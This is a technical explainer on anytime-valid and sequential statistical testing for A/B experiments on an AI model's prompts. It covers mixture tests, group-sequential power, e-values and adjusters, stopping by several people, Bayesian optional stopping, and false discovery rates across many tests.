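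### What the guarantee assumes

Ville's inequality is exact, but the mixture test relies on a normal approximation with an estimated variance. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, which applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* that earlier work on the mixture test, including that of Johari and colleagues, used approximations that hold at a fixed sample size to support decisions at sample sizes that depend on the data.

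They fill the gap with the asymptotic confidence sequence, a series of intervals whose width, divided by that of some exact confidence sequence, approaches 1 as data accumulate. They prove that the normal-mixture intervals qualify if users' outcomes are independent, come from one distribution, and meet a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as a thumbs-up, meet that last condition.

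The result still relies on large samples, so a platform should not test after the first handful of users. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, describes the usual remedy, which is to wait for a burn-in period, for example until 20 users in total, before testing. He also found that the approximation gets worse for events that happen to 1% of users or fewer, so tests detect fewer real effects than planned.

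Random assignment matters as much here as in any A/B test. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users receive. Repeat visitors break the assumption that observations are independent, which also complicated Meta's group-sequential plan.

Some platforms send more users to whichever version is ahead. Johari and colleagues prove that the mixture test remains valid when platforms do this, if the average success rate of the two versions is known. In practice the platform must estimate that rate, and Johari and colleagues did not know how much the estimate might raise the false-positive rate.

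The effect should also be stable. If it changes, the method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues still works under somewhat different conditions, but its intervals cover the average effect so far. Suppose a new prompt's novelty raises the thumbs-up rate by one point in the first week and has no effect afterwards. After two weeks of equal traffic, the average effect is half a point. A test that rejects "no effect" is correct about the average, but the team would be wrong to expect any benefit in the third week.

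### What anytime validity costs

Johari and colleagues compared how many users the mixture test and an ordinary fixed-sample test would need, using more than 40,000 past experiments from the commercial platform. They set alpha at 10% for both tests. For the fixed-sample test, they calculated the number of users needed for 80% power, treating each experiment's observed effect as the true one. The mixture test sometimes needed fewer users, but it could also need two to three times as many.

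That benchmark assumes a planner who knows the effect. When Johari and colleagues supposed that the planner's guess was wrong by 30% or 50%, the mixture test was usually much shorter than the fixed one. This makes sense for planners who expect too small an effect, because a test designed for half the true effect needs four times as many users. But planners who expect too large an effect run short fixed tests that often miss the improvement, and a comparison of test lengths does not count those misses.

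The Spotify simulations that showed the effect of a wrong planned maximum also compare the power of always-valid and group-sequential tests. Each simulated experiment had 500 users per group, normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, and a true improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. The tests were one-sided with alpha at 5%, and Spotify ran 100,000 replications of each setting. An ordinary test, read once at the end, would have about 94% power here. The sequential tests had the following power:

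| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | Look after every pair of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, correct planned maximum | 90% | 89% | not run |
| Group-sequential, planned maximum 50% too high | 83% | 82% | not run |
| Mixture test, tuned to the true effect | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Mixture test, tuned to half the true effect | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| Alpha divided equally among looks | 75% | 62% | 40% |

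The group-sequential rows use a spending function that grows with the square of the data fraction. A steeper function, which saves more alpha for the end, had slightly more power when the planned maximum was right (about 93%) but fell to about 71% when it was too high. The always-valid tests had false-positive rates of 1% to 3%, below the permitted 5%, because they guard against a false positive after every user, indefinitely, and these experiments used only a small part of that protection. With 14 looks, even the crude method of dividing alpha equally among them had more power than the mixture test.

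Every experiment had a fixed end, which favoured group-sequential tests. Spotify notes that the results might differ if the data are skewed or the experimenter has to estimate the variances. Always-valid tests also keep their guarantee when an experiment runs past its planned maximum.

Adding more users can make up for an always-valid test's lower power. Schultzberg calculated the maximum sample needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test. The mixture test tuned to the expected effect needs about 2.1 times the fixed sample. Two other confidence sequences in commercial use need 2.5 to 2.6 times the fixed sample, and can need 3 times for small effects with a short burn-in. Many tests will stop before reaching these maximums.

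Part of the figure for the mixture test comes from using a two-sided boundary in a one-sided test, which leaves about half the permitted false positives unused. The mixture test's maximum sample size is only about 1.65 times that of an ordinary two-sided 5% test. If the prompt team expected an improvement of half a point, the ordinary two-sided test would need about 56,500 users per group and the mixture test at most about 93,000. Spotify's *What Makes a Good Sample Size Calculator?* puts the extra users for an O'Brien-Fleming plan at a few percent.

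Some platforms require more users than necessary because their calculators include only the chance of rejecting on the last day. Schultzberg explains in *Accurate Sample Size for Always-Valid Inference* (2026) that a test with a 74% chance of rejecting at the end may have 80% power once early rejections are included. Correcting this reduced the required sample by a median of 9.5% across 713 metrics from 283 Spotify experiments. Such savings matter when many teams want the same users, as on the home screen of Spotify's mobile app, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year.

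Spotify now offers its experimenters both methods and uses group-sequential tests by default. Its *What is Always-Valid Inference?* recommends the always-valid method when nobody can predict the sample size, when a test has no planned end, or when outside events such as a launch date may force a stop.

### Can anytime validity be free?

Koning and van Meer (2025) argue in *Anytime Validity is Free* that anytime validity need not reduce power. Their example is a test with 100 observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary one-sided z-test at the end has 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power even if it uses the true effect size, and 47% if the effect has to be estimated from the data. But they show that any ordinary test with a fixed maximum sample size can be turned into an anytime-valid one that gives exactly the same result at the end.

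At each moment, the team calculates the probability that the final test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that the null is true for all the data still to come. For a one-sided z-test, this is

Φ((z√t − c)/√(1 − t)),

where z is the current z-score, t is the fraction of the data that has arrived, c is the final threshold, and Φ is the same function as in the spending formulas. The number starts at alpha and ends at 1 if the test rejects or 0 if it does not. Under the null, its expected next value always equals its current value. Dividing it by alpha therefore gives a fair gambler's wealth, which starts at $1 and ends at either $20 or nothing when alpha is 5%.

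In the ten-day prompt test, with a one-sided alpha of 5%, the probability would be 14% on day 2, 34% on day 4, 48% on day 6 and 67% on day 8. On day 10 it would be 100%, and the team would reject the null, as in the ordinary test.

However, the team cannot reject on day 8. For a z-test, the probability reaches 1 only when all the data are in, because extreme results on the last day could still reverse the outcome. If the team stops on day 8 anyway, Koning and van Meer prove that it can start a new test on fresh users with an alpha of 67%. The overall false-positive rate stays at 5% because tests of useless changes rarely reach 67%. If the team instead rejects as soon as the probability reaches some limit γ, Ville's inequality caps the false-positive rate at α/γ. With γ at 80%, the cap is 6.25%.

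The method also needs a maximum sample size fixed in advance. If the final test does not reject, the gambler has no money left to bet, so the team cannot extend the test as it could with the mixture test. Koning and van Meer do not recommend that everyone adopt these tests and see them mainly as a link between classical and anytime-valid statistics. "Free" means that the test loses no power at the planned end. A team that wants to reject before then, or to continue afterwards, still has to give up some power.

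Their theory also helps explain why always-valid tests have less power. They prove that any anytime-valid test that cannot be improved outright is the running version of some final test. For the sequential likelihood-ratio test, that final test has a very large sample and a very small alpha. In one example, with 100 observations and an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the likelihood ratio nearly matches the running version of a z-test whose alpha is about 0.0000037. A team that uses the likelihood-ratio test to decide at the 5% level within two weeks is using a method designed for a much longer and stricter test.

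## Does the guarantee hold when different people decide when to stop?

The false-positive guarantee of an always-valid p-value holds even if several people can stop the test at any time, as long as they all read the same p-value and set alpha beforehand. For example, the prompt team may stop the test based on the results so far, a product manager may want an answer before a launch, or an engineer may need the traffic for something else. The guarantee can fail if someone changes the data, the question or alpha after seeing results.

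### Many people watching one test

Suppose ten people watch the same always-valid test of a useless prompt, and any of them may declare a winner once the gambler's wealth has reached $20. One checks every hour, another on Fridays, and a third only when another team's test has just ended. No one can raise a false alarm unless the wealth reaches $20, and the chance that it ever does is at most 5%, so the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is also at most 5%.

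The guarantee holds whatever each person's reasons for stopping. Choe and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that if a p-value is valid for every stopping rule based on one record of information, it is also valid, without correction, for every rule based on a larger record. The guarantee even covers a moment picked in hindsight, because someone who picks the peak of the gambler's wealth will find $20 only if the wealth reached $20.

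People watching the same test can also use different significance levels. Johari and colleagues say one benefit of a valid p-value is that each observer can apply her own tolerance for error. If a cautious manager uses 1% and the prompt team uses 5%, the manager raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time. The chance that either of them raises one is still at most 5%, because wealth that has reached the manager's threshold of $100 has also reached the team's threshold of $20.

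A group-sequential test's guarantee still holds when several people watch the results, but only if they all follow one plan. Suppose one analyst uses Pocock's thresholds for five looks, another uses O'Brien and Fleming's, and the company launches the prompt if either test rejects the null. Each plan has a 5% false-positive rate, so the combined rate for two such plans could be as high as 10%. Here it is about 7%, because the same unlucky data often cross both sets of thresholds. In effect, the company is using the lower of the two thresholds at each look, which is 2.41 for the first three looks, 2.28 for the fourth and 2.04 for the fifth.

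Always-valid tests have the same weakness if the analysts place different bets. If two analysts choose different values of τ for the mixture test, their wealth will differ, and the chance that at least one of them reaches $20 can again be as high as 10%. They can solve this by agreeing beforehand to average their wealth and wait for the average to reach $20. The average of two fair bets is also fair, so the chance of this happening is again at most 5%, but if one analyst's wealth falls to nothing, the other's must reach $40.

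### Why e-values need more care

The guarantee for an always-valid p-value limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches a threshold, while the guarantee for an e-value limits its average to 1. Someone who uses extra information to decide when to stop can raise that average above 1, even though the wealth still reaches $20 no more than 5% of the time.

For example, suppose a dashboard updates the gambler's wealth every night, but an analyst can see today's results in the raw logs. There has been one deciding pair today, and the gambler staked 20% of her $1 on it. If the new prompt lost, the analyst ends the test before the update and reports the $1 still on the dashboard. If it won, she waits for the update and reports $1.20. When the prompts are equally good, each case is equally likely, so she reports $1.10 on average. The average exceeds $1, even though the bet was fair, because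 she knew the result before deciding whether to count it.

Choe and Ramdas give a less obvious example, in which a portfolio manager wants to know whether days of high volatility occur at random. A method called the conformal test martingale scores how unusual each day's result is compared with earlier days and bets on the scores. These bets are fair if the decision to stop depends only on the scores. Choe and Ramdas simulated random sequences in which 30% of days were volatile and stopped each one after the first run of five calm days, a rule that requires the raw data. Over 10,000 runs, the mean value at stopping was 1.39, although an e-value's mean should be at most 1. Another method, whose guarantee covers anyone who sees the raw data, had a mean of 0.25.

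In technical terms, the first method is an e-process only in a filtration that leaves out the raw data. Choe and Ramdas repair it with a function called an adjuster, which they apply to the highest wealth so far, m. Whatever anyone knows, the chance that m ever reaches x is at most 1/x. The expected value of an increasing function A(m) is therefore at most

∫₁^∞ A(m)/m² dm.

If this integral is at most 1, A(m) is an e-value no matter what information people use to decide when to stop. One simple choice is A(m) = √m − 1, for which the integral equals 1.

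The adjustment removes much of the evidence when the evidence is moderate. A peak of $20 becomes an e-value of about 3.5, and an adjusted value of 20 requires a peak of $441. Choe and Ramdas generally use another adjuster, which keeps more of the evidence when the peak is very high. That adjuster reduced the mean in the volatility example from 1.39 to 0.60.

They also measured the effect on power by averaging the two methods and testing at the 10% level on sequences whose rate of volatile days shifted back and forth. The test detected one moderate shift in 65% of runs with an adjuster and 84% without one, though the unadjusted average is not valid evidence. Both versions detected the larger shifts every time. Another advantage of an adjusted value is that it never falls, because it depends on the peak so far.

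A team that only wants to accept or reject a change at a preset level does not need an adjuster, because the p-value guarantee already covers that decision. The adjuster matters when someone wants to use the e-value in a further calculation. Suppose one analyst bets on thumbs-up and another on the length of conversations, both against the claim that the new prompt has no effect on users. A manager who sees both records decides when to stop. Choe and Ramdas's method adjusts each analyst's wealth and then averages the two.

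### Information that changes the data

Random assignment protects A/B tests from many kinds of outside information. A coin toss decides which user in each pair sees the new prompt, and news about a competitor or the result of a test on other users does not help anyone predict the next toss. If the two prompts are interchangeable, the bet is still fair for people who know these things, so even an unadjusted e-value stays valid when they stop the test because of them. The analyst with the raw logs caused a problem because she knew the results of tosses that the dashboard had not yet counted.

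Outside information does more damage if it affects who receives which version. Suppose a manager hears on Friday that the new prompt did well in another country, and raises its share of traffic from 50% to 90% for the weekend. Users give a thumbs-up in 10% of conversations on Friday and 14% at the weekend, whichever prompt they get. With 10,000 users in each period, the expected totals are:

| | New prompt | Old prompt |
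|---|---|---|
| Friday | 500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Weekend | 1,260 of 9,000 | 140 of 1,000 |
| Total | 1,760 of 14,000 (12.6%) | 640 of 6,000 (10.7%) |

The new prompt leads by almost two percentage points even though it has no effect. A sequential test that compares the totals will count this lead as evidence that the new prompt is better, and more data of the same kind will make the evidence look stronger. The team could avoid the problem by comparing the prompts within each period, or by using a bet that accounts for each user's chance of receiving the new prompt.

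Removing data can cause similar trouble. If an engineer deletes Tuesday's results after seeing that the new prompt did badly that day, the remaining bets are no longer fair, even if there really was an outage on Tuesday, because she might not have looked for one on a good day. A rule written in advance, such as excluding every hour when the service was down, avoids this as long as the new prompt does not cause the outages.

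### Handing a test to another team

Suppose the prompt team runs out of time with $6. The product team thinks this is promising, so it repeats the comparison on new users, starting again with $1 and ending with $5. The combined evidence is 6 × 5 = 30, because a gambler who carried the $6 into the second test would have left with $30. This is more than the 20 needed at the 5% level.

Whatever happened in the first test, the second bet has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, so the product does too, even if the second test took place only because the first went well. Grünwald (2022) calls this optional continuation in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*. Ordinary p-values cannot be multiplied this way. If two teams tested a useless change on separate users and multiplied their p-values, the product would be 0.05 or less about 20% of the time.

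Medical researchers often combine trials that no single person controls. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this called accumulation bias. Researchers are more likely to run further trials after a promising first trial than after a disappointing one, which may end the research. If the promising result was a false positive, including it in the later meta-analysis makes the treatment look better than it is. This bias occurs even if everyone publishes everything and acts sensibly.

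Their solution is an anytime-valid analysis of all the trials together. They applied it to seven trials of whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, protected healthcare workers from Covid-19. Five of these trials stopped recruiting early, and nobody can be sure whether disappointing results influenced those decisions. The estimated infection rate with the vaccine was 0.98 times the rate without it. The anytime-valid 95% interval ran from 0.76 to 1.27, whereas an ordinary one would run from about 0.83 to 1.16. The wider interval is valid regardless of why each trial stopped. The method also let the researchers conclude by the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.

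The researchers do not have to set a maximum number of trials. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) shows that they can start new trials or extend old ones at any time and still stay within the error limit. The main condition, according to *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), is that the calculation includes all the data collected so far.

Sometimes this protection is unnecessary. Ter Schure and colleagues describe five mpox trials that began without reference to one another's results. Further trials were unlikely because the outbreak had ended. Ordinary intervals were therefore valid, and anytime-valid ones would have been wider for no benefit. The same applies to two A/B tests that a company schedules in advance and runs in full, whatever the first one finds.

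### Starting again after a failure

Suppose the prompt team ends with 10 cents instead of $6. If the product team continues the same test, it inherits the 10 cents and has to multiply them by 200 to reach $20. Starting again with a fresh dollar and ignoring the earlier result would be much easier.

Suppose up to ten teams test the same useless change in turn, each on new users at the 5% level, until one of them gets a significant result. Each team's test is valid, but the company launches the change after any significant result, so its probability of launching the useless change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

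A company that expects restarts could divide the first dollar into ten stakes of 10 cents, one for each attempt, and add up the results. Each attempt would still have to turn 10 cents into as much as $20, which amounts to testing at the 0.5% level, but a bad start would not hurt later attempts.

In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) list "Continuous Testing until Win" as a bad practice. In their example, a team keeps modifying a feature and testing it until one version succeeds. If the versions were identical, the team could multiply the evidence from all the attempts, including the failures. Deng and colleagues consider combining evidence from modified versions an open problem. A version that is different enough is a new hypothesis, which raises the separate problem of false positives across many tests.

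Teams can also restart without collecting any new data. For example, a team might run an ordinary test to its planned end, fail to get a significant result, and then analyse the same data again with a sequential method. That gives it two chances to reject the null hypothesis, so if each method is used at the 5% level, the false-positive rate can be as high as 10%.

### Choosing the metric or the level afterwards

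Ten people who each watch a different metric are running ten tests. Each metric has its own gambler, who has up to a 5% chance of reaching $20 if the change does nothing. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be 40%, as with the restarts. The same is true of separate groups of users, such as ten countries. Always-valid methods let people choose when to stop, but they do not correct for choosing the best metric or country afterwards.

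The team can correct for this by requiring the gambler on any single metric to reach $200, which divides the 5% equally among the ten. It can also average the ten gamblers' wealth and reject the claim that nothing improved when the average reaches $20. Averaging works better if several metrics show moderate evidence, but the team can't tell from the average which of them improved.

People may also choose alpha after seeing the result. A team that planned to test at 5% gets a p-value of 0.008 and announces that the result is "significant at the 1% level". Koning (2023) calculates the effect of this habit in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*. Suppose the team claims the 1% level whenever the p-value is at most 0.01, and otherwise tests at 5%. When the null is true:

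- In 1% of tests the team claims the 1% level, and it rejects a true null every time. The error rate in this group is 100%, or 100 times the claimed level.
- In the other 99% it uses the 5% level, and it rejects about 4% of the time. The error rate is about 0.81 times the claimed level.

The average ratio is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81, or about 1.8, but it should be at most 1. If the team always claimed the exact p-value as its significance level, the average would be infinite. Always-valid p-values have the same problem, because their guarantee allows people to choose the stopping time but not the level.

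The choice of level matters most when it determines how much is at stake. Grünwald's example is a vaccine that officials might give to people over 60, people over 40, or everyone, depending on how strong the evidence is. His numbers also work for a product launch. Suppose a company accepts an expected loss of 1 unit when a change is useless, and has three possible launches:

| Launch | Loss if the change is useless | p-value that seems to justify it | e-value needed |
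|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| One country | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Everyone | 500 | 0.2% | 500 |

If the manager picks the largest launch that the p-value seems to justify, the expected loss from a useless change is 4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6 units. Sometimes a striking result also leads people to propose a bigger launch. In Grünwald's example of this, the expected loss is 3 units, and with more options it can grow without limit.

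E-values prevent this. If the manager chooses only launches whose loss is no larger than the e-value, the average loss cannot exceed the average e-value, which is at most 1. She can choose the launch after seeing the data, without knowing what options her colleagues would have proposed if the results had been different. Koning proves that this kind of protection requires e-values. A p-value is safe to use as its own level exactly when 1/p is an e-value.

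This safety requires stronger evidence. In one of Koning's examples, an ordinary likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level rejects when the ratio exceeds 3.14, while the e-value test requires a ratio of 20. The guarantee also holds only on average, so every claim at the 1% level could still be false. *Axioms for validity* (2026) notes that researchers are uncertain whether this average is the right thing to control. Because the guarantee depends on an expected value, a manager who uses raw data that the e-value leaves out to decide when to stop the test needs to apply an adjuster first.

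### Early winners look better than they are

Valid sequential tests, like ordinary peeking, can exaggerate the size of an improvement. Suppose the new prompt really raises the thumbs-up rate by half a percentage point, and the team uses the mixture test with τ set to half a point. At 10,000 users per group, the test requires a z-score of 3.44, or a lead of 1.46 percentage points. If the team declares a winner by then, the improvement it reports will be at least 2.9 times the true one.

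*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that if a test stops only when its result crosses an upper boundary, the average when it stops is too high. If the test also has a fixed end date, tests that reach that date without crossing the boundary have averages that are too low. A company that looks only at its early winners will therefore expect too much from them and may be too pessimistic about changes that never won.

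Stricter stopping thresholds do not prevent exaggerated effect estimates. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) found that stopping early for success under a Bayesian rule also exaggerated the estimated effect. It quotes earlier work which found that the risk of exaggeration is greater when the data cross a stricter threshold.

Statistical corrections depend on knowing how the test stopped. Perini and colleagues note that their sequential estimates assume the test ends when the plan requires it. If one manager stops at the boundary and another waits a few days for confirmation, a correction designed for the first will be wrong for the second.

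A confidence sequence's 95% guarantee holds under any stopping rule, so the team can report the current interval no matter who ended the test. But the guarantee applies across all tests taken together, and the intervals from tests that stopped early with an apparent win may miss the true effect more often. If the company needs an accurate estimate, it can keep a small control group after the launch and measure the improvement again using only new data.

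How much to correct an estimate depends on what the company will do with it. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a company that picks one version and stops experimenting should worry about the bias in that version's estimate, while a company that keeps testing and choosing versions needs a different correction.

### Do Bayesians need to care who stops?

Many Bayesian statisticians argue that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. A Bayesian calculates the posterior odds that the change works by multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit "it works" than "it does nothing". The experimenter's stopping plan does not appear in this calculation.

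Deng and colleagues prove a version of this claim for A/B tests. If the posterior odds are 9 to 1 when a test stops, there is a 90% chance that the change works, even if the team stopped because the odds had just reached 9 to 1. If half of a huge number of tests are of working changes and half are of useless ones, any sequence of data with a Bayes factor of 9 occurs nine times as often among the working changes. The stopping rule depends only on the data, so it treats the same sequence the same way whether or not the change works, and the ratio stays at nine to one.

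They checked this with 100,000 simulated tests of up to 100 observations, half with no effect and half with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A test rejected the null if the odds reached 9 to 1:

| | Read once at the end | Stopped as soon as odds reach 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among useless changes | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Power | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| False discovery rate | 3.7% | 9% |

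Early stopping more than tripled the false-positive rate, but the FDR stayed below the 10% limit implied by odds of 9 to 1. Tests that could stop early needed only about 55 observations on average. Deng and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach when a platform runs many tests and the overall share of useful launches matters. They prefer to control the false-positive rate in clinical trials, where a single false positive can be very harmful.

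The argument depends on the prior being right. In the simulation, the prior was that half of all changes work, and half of them did. If only 10% work, the same rule would produce about 5.4 false positives and 6 true ones in every 100 tests, for an FDR of 47%. The team would still believe that at least 90% of its winners were real. If it used the correct prior odds of 1 to 9, it would need a Bayes factor of 81 before stopping.

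The prior also has to describe how large the effects are. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) test this in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* with a common default prior that allows for very large effects. In one example, this prior gives a new fertiliser more than a 1 in 20 chance of making corn at least six metres taller. When they simulated a fertiliser that made wheat 30 centimetres taller, the reported odds were roughly right with a fixed sample size, but on average much too high when they stopped early.

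Some Bayesian methods offer no protection against peeking. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) compare several in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*. One popular method starts with a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, and stops when the probability that the new version is better passes a set limit. With a limit of 97.5%, this is the same as ordinary peeking with a z-score threshold of 1.96.

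Stopping when the Bayes factor is large does limit false positives. For a simple null, the Bayes factor is also the gambler's wealth, so a change with no effect has at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 9, even if the prior is wrong. Schultzberg and Frånberg also study priors estimated from a company's past tests. When these priors were accurate, they gave the smallest errors in the estimated effects, which helps reduce the exaggerated estimates for early winners. This only works if the next change resembles the earlier ones.

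People with inside knowledge can break the Bayesian guarantee even if the prior is right. Suppose an engineer knows which changes are useless. She stops their tests as soon as the odds reach 9 to 1, and lets the others run until 100 to 1. Every test that ends near 9 to 1 is a false positive, although the posterior gives each of those changes a 90% chance of working. The limit on false positives still holds, because her knowledge doesn't make a useless change more likely to reach any given Bayes factor.

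### Who can decide what

The table compares two guarantees. The first is that the chance of a false positive is at most 5%, with alpha set beforehand. The second is that an e-value averages at most 1 when the null is true.

| Who decides what | False positives at most 5% | E-value averages at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several people may stop one test, using its shared record | Holds | Holds |
| Someone stops because of unrelated news | Holds | Holds |
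| Someone stops after seeing data that the record leaves out | Holds | Needs an adjuster |
| Someone picks the best moment in hindsight | Holds | Needs an adjuster |
| Two people use different tests, and either can launch | Up to 10% | Holds for an average fixed in advance |
| Someone changes the traffic split or removes data because of the results | Can fail | Can fail |
| A second team adds new users and multiplies the evidence | Holds | Holds |
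| Ten teams test the same change in turn and forget the failures | Up to 40% | Fails for the best result alone |
| Someone picks the best of ten independent metrics | Up to 40% | Fails for the best metric alone |
| Someone chooses alpha or the size of the launch afterwards | Fails | Holds, so the expected loss stays limited |

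## How many false positives remain when every team's test is valid?

Suppose 40 teams each test a change to the AI assistant in the same quarter, and none of the changes has any effect. Each team has its own users and a valid one-sided test at the 5% level, so a useless change passes the test 5% of the time, no matter how often the team checks the results. On average, two of the 40 changes will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

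*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) calls this kind of programme "doubly sequential" because data accumulate within each test and tests accumulate across the company. An always-valid p-value accounts only for the accumulation of data within a test. Many technology companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. If 10,000 of one company's tests were of changes that had no effect, a 5% significance level would produce about 500 false positives.

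### What share of the winners is useless?

The harm depends on how many real improvements win alongside the useless changes. Suppose the teams test 1,000 changes over several years, 100 of the changes help, and each test has 80% power. The second column assumes that peeking raises the false-positive rate to 14%, roughly the rate from checking an ordinary 5% test five times.

| | True 5% level | Peeking raises the level to 14% |
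|---|---|---|
| Useless changes accepted | 45 of 900 | 126 of 900 |
| Helpful changes accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of accepted changes that are useless | 36% | 61% |

Peeking also raises power, but even if it caught all 100 helpful changes, 56% of the accepted changes would be useless. Always-valid inference brings the false positive rate from 14% back down to 5%, but 36% of the accepted changes are still useless because teams test nine useless changes for every helpful one.

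The 5% false-positive rate is an upper limit, and short always-valid tests stay below it. In Spotify's simulations, always-valid tests had false-positive rates of 1% to 3%, and the best-tuned mixture test had 72% power with 14 looks. With those figures, between 11% and 27% of accepted changes would be useless. A company cannot count on rates this low, because the false-positive rate rises as tests run longer. Low power also increases the share of useless changes, which would reach 53% with a true false-positive rate of 5% and power of only 40%.

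### Success rates on real platforms

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, address common misunderstandings of A/B tests, including what a significant result means. In slides on the paper, Kohavi (2022) lists the share of tested ideas that succeed at several companies, together with the "false positive risk", the probability that a significant improvement is false:

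| False positive risk | Success rate | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 10% | Netflix, Booking.com and Google Ads |
| 15% | 15% | Bing |
| 11.1% | 20% | Estimate by Avinash Kaushik, a web-analytics author |
| 5.9% | 33% | Microsoft |

At a 10% success rate, the risk is 22% here but 36% in the example above because the figures here assume a two-sided 5% test, in which a useless change wins only 2.5% of the time. The slides also give a success rate of 8% for Airbnb Search, which means a risk of 26% by the same formula. Airbnb's search team lowered its significance level to 1%, which would cut the risk to about 7% if power stayed at 80%, but that takes about 50% more users per test.

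Some vendors of testing software report 1 minus the p-value as "confidence", a label Kohavi considers misleading. At a company where 10% of ideas succeed, about 22% of the winners shown with at least 95% confidence would be false positives, even if every test were run perfectly.

A company can observe how often its tests produce a winner, but this differs from its true success rate because it includes false positives and omits missed improvements. If the true success rate is s, one-sided 5% tests with 80% power produce a winner 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) of the time. At Atlassian, eight of 46 group-sequential tests (17%) ended with a winner. Solving for s gives a true success rate of about 16.5%, so roughly two of the eight winners were probably useless. The estimate is rough because there were so few tests, and it assumes that they had their intended level and power.

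Kohavi and Chen (2024), in *False Positives in A/B Tests*, give several ways to make this kind of estimate, with examples from Expedia and Optimizely. They find that success rates are most commonly 10% to 20%. They propose selectively extending experiments with a group-sequential design, which reduces false positives and increases power for a small increase in running time. The simplest version is to test every winner again on new users. In the example with 1,000 changes, about two of the 45 useless winners and 64 of the 80 helpful ones would pass a second 5% test, so only 3% of the changes that passed twice would be useless.

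Berman and Van den Bulte (2021), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, estimated the false discovery rate from 4,964 effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. Using three methods, they got estimates of 18% to 25% for two-sided tests at the 5% level and 28% to 37% at the 10% level. They attribute these rates mostly to the roughly 70% of changes that had no effect, and less to low power. That share is compatible with success rates of 10% to 20%, because some of the other 30% made things worse.

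Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. They estimated that this raised the false discovery rate (FDR) from 33% to 40% among the affected experiments, so about one in three winners there would have been false even without peeking. Assuming that a false winner makes people stop looking for something better, they estimated the expected loss in lift (the improvement in the metric) at 1.95%, which is larger than about three-quarters of the lifts they observed.

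These figures come mostly from websites, and AI programmes may differ. Seven of the eight CharacterFlywheel versions released after launch beat their predecessors. If seven in eight candidates really help, testing at the 5% level produces winners of which fewer than 1% are useless. But Meta had already screened the ingredients of those releases, and their success rate may have been much lower.

### Correcting for the number of tests

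The oldest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides alpha by the number of tests, m. With 40 tests and an alpha of 0.05, each team needs a p-value of 0.00125 or less. Like dividing alpha among looks, this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, even if the tests share users or are otherwise dependent.

The Bonferroni correction reduces power. A one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 30% at the corrected level of 0.00125, and restoring it to 80% takes 2.4 times as many users. If four of the 40 changes help, the teams would detect an average of 3.2 of them without the correction and 1.2 with it.

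In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method (BH), which limits the FDR. The manager sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. She then rejects the null for the k smallest. For dependent tests there is a general version, which divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or 4.28 for 40 tests. The table shows an invented quarter in which six of the 40 teams have p-values below 0.05:

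| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | BH threshold | General BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00029 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 | 0.00058 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 | 0.00088 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 | 0.00117 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 | 0.00146 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.00125 | 0.00750 | 0.00175 |

The company would accept all six changes without a correction, one with Bonferroni, four with BH, and none with general BH. The four accepted under BH include the third, even though its p-value is above the threshold for its rank, because the fourth p-value meets the threshold for its rank.

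BH works because it compares the number of small p-values with the number expected by chance. If all 40 changes were useless, on average 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 of them would have a p-value of 0.005 or less. Four teams have p-values that low, so about 0.2/4, or 5%, of their results should be false positives. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives three proofs that, when the tests are independent and the p-values of true nulls are uniformly distributed, the FDR is exactly αm₀/m, where m is the number of tests and m₀ is the number of true nulls. With α = 0.05 and 36 useless changes out of 40, the FDR is 4.5%.

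The FDR is an average over many quarters. If the company accepts four changes every quarter and at most one is useless, an FDR of 5% means one quarter in five includes a useless change. When there are few tests or the results are strongly correlated, Robertson and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, the false discovery exceedance, which limits the probability that the share of false discoveries ever goes above a chosen value.

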